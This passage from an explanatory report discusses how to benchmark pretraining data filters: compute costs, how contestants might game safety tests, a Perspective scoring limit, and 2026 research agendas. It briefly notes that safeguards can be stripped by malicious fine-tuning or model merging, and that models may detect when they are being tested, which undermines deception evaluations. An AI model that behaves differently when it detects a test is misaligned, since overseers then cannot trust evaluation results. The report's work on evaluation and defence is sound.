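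Post-training and testing add very little compute to pretraining, which eases the more practical worry about extra training. Sam and colleagues pretrained each 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 processors for six to seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Fine-tuning took four processors about four hours, or 16 processor-hours, 0.3% as much. They ran the evaluations on a single, less powerful processor. Even with several kinds of post-training, the added compute would probably be around 1% of pretraining.

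Repeated pretraining is the main expense. A contest with ten entries and one unfiltered baseline needs 11 runs. Running the baseline and the three leading entries two more times each would add eight runs, an increase of 73%. Training on random samples of the same size as each entry could add more, but these runs are needed only when a filter leaves so little text that the model has to repeat it. Otherwise, the unfiltered baseline can serve as the control for every entry.

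Contestants could also game published safety tests by adding documents that resemble the test situations, or by removing every mention of a group so that a classifier flags less. Hidden questions help against the first tactic. But in ParetoRSI-Gym, the hidden questions for four of the five domains come from the same benchmark as the visible ones, so an agent could still learn that benchmark's style. For tests of conduct, the organisers should hide whole types of situation, not just individual questions.

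Hidden questions don't help if the measure itself is wrong. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. A model's output could therefore turn abusive after that point without affecting its score. They recommend that the developers of any replacement state what it measures and for whom, take context into account, and keep a record of every version. A benchmark would also need to report pass rates and dialect results alongside toxicity, to show when a contestant had lowered toxicity by deleting a community's text.

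### What two research agendas from 2026 ask for

In their review of models whose weights anyone can download, Casper and colleagues ask which kinds of harm data curation can prevent, and how to make filters work across languages, types of media and larger models. They also ask whether a model can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data, and whether filtering one subject damages abilities in another. A curation benchmark that measures outcomes separately could help answer the last question by comparing the same filter's effects on several subjects.

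A benchmark could also require every entry to state how much data its filter removed and how much computation the filter used, details that developers reportedly leave out of their own reports. The amount of computation may be small. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

Casper and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to test what happens when someone deliberately modifies a model. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method, but removing parts of a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. They know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests of malicious fine-tuning before release. They warn that without such tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that perform well in an evaluation but are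 easy to remove. Contestants in a curation benchmark would have the same incentive if it tested only unmodified models.

An international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 led to a broader agenda, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The agenda's recommendations include better ways to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, filters that are accurate and efficient in many languages, and evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Such detection is a particular problem for tests of deception.

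The same agenda recommends that developers share filters for material such as child sexual abuse images and instructions for biological weapons, because no developer benefits from having it in their data. Sharing would save work and raise standards, but it would also spread a filter's mistakes to every model trained with it. As with DataComp's safety screening, comparing those models would not reveal the mistakes. Developers would need to audit a shared filter's pass rates by language and group before adopting it. Where the material is legal to hold, they would also need to train at least one model without the filter for comparison.
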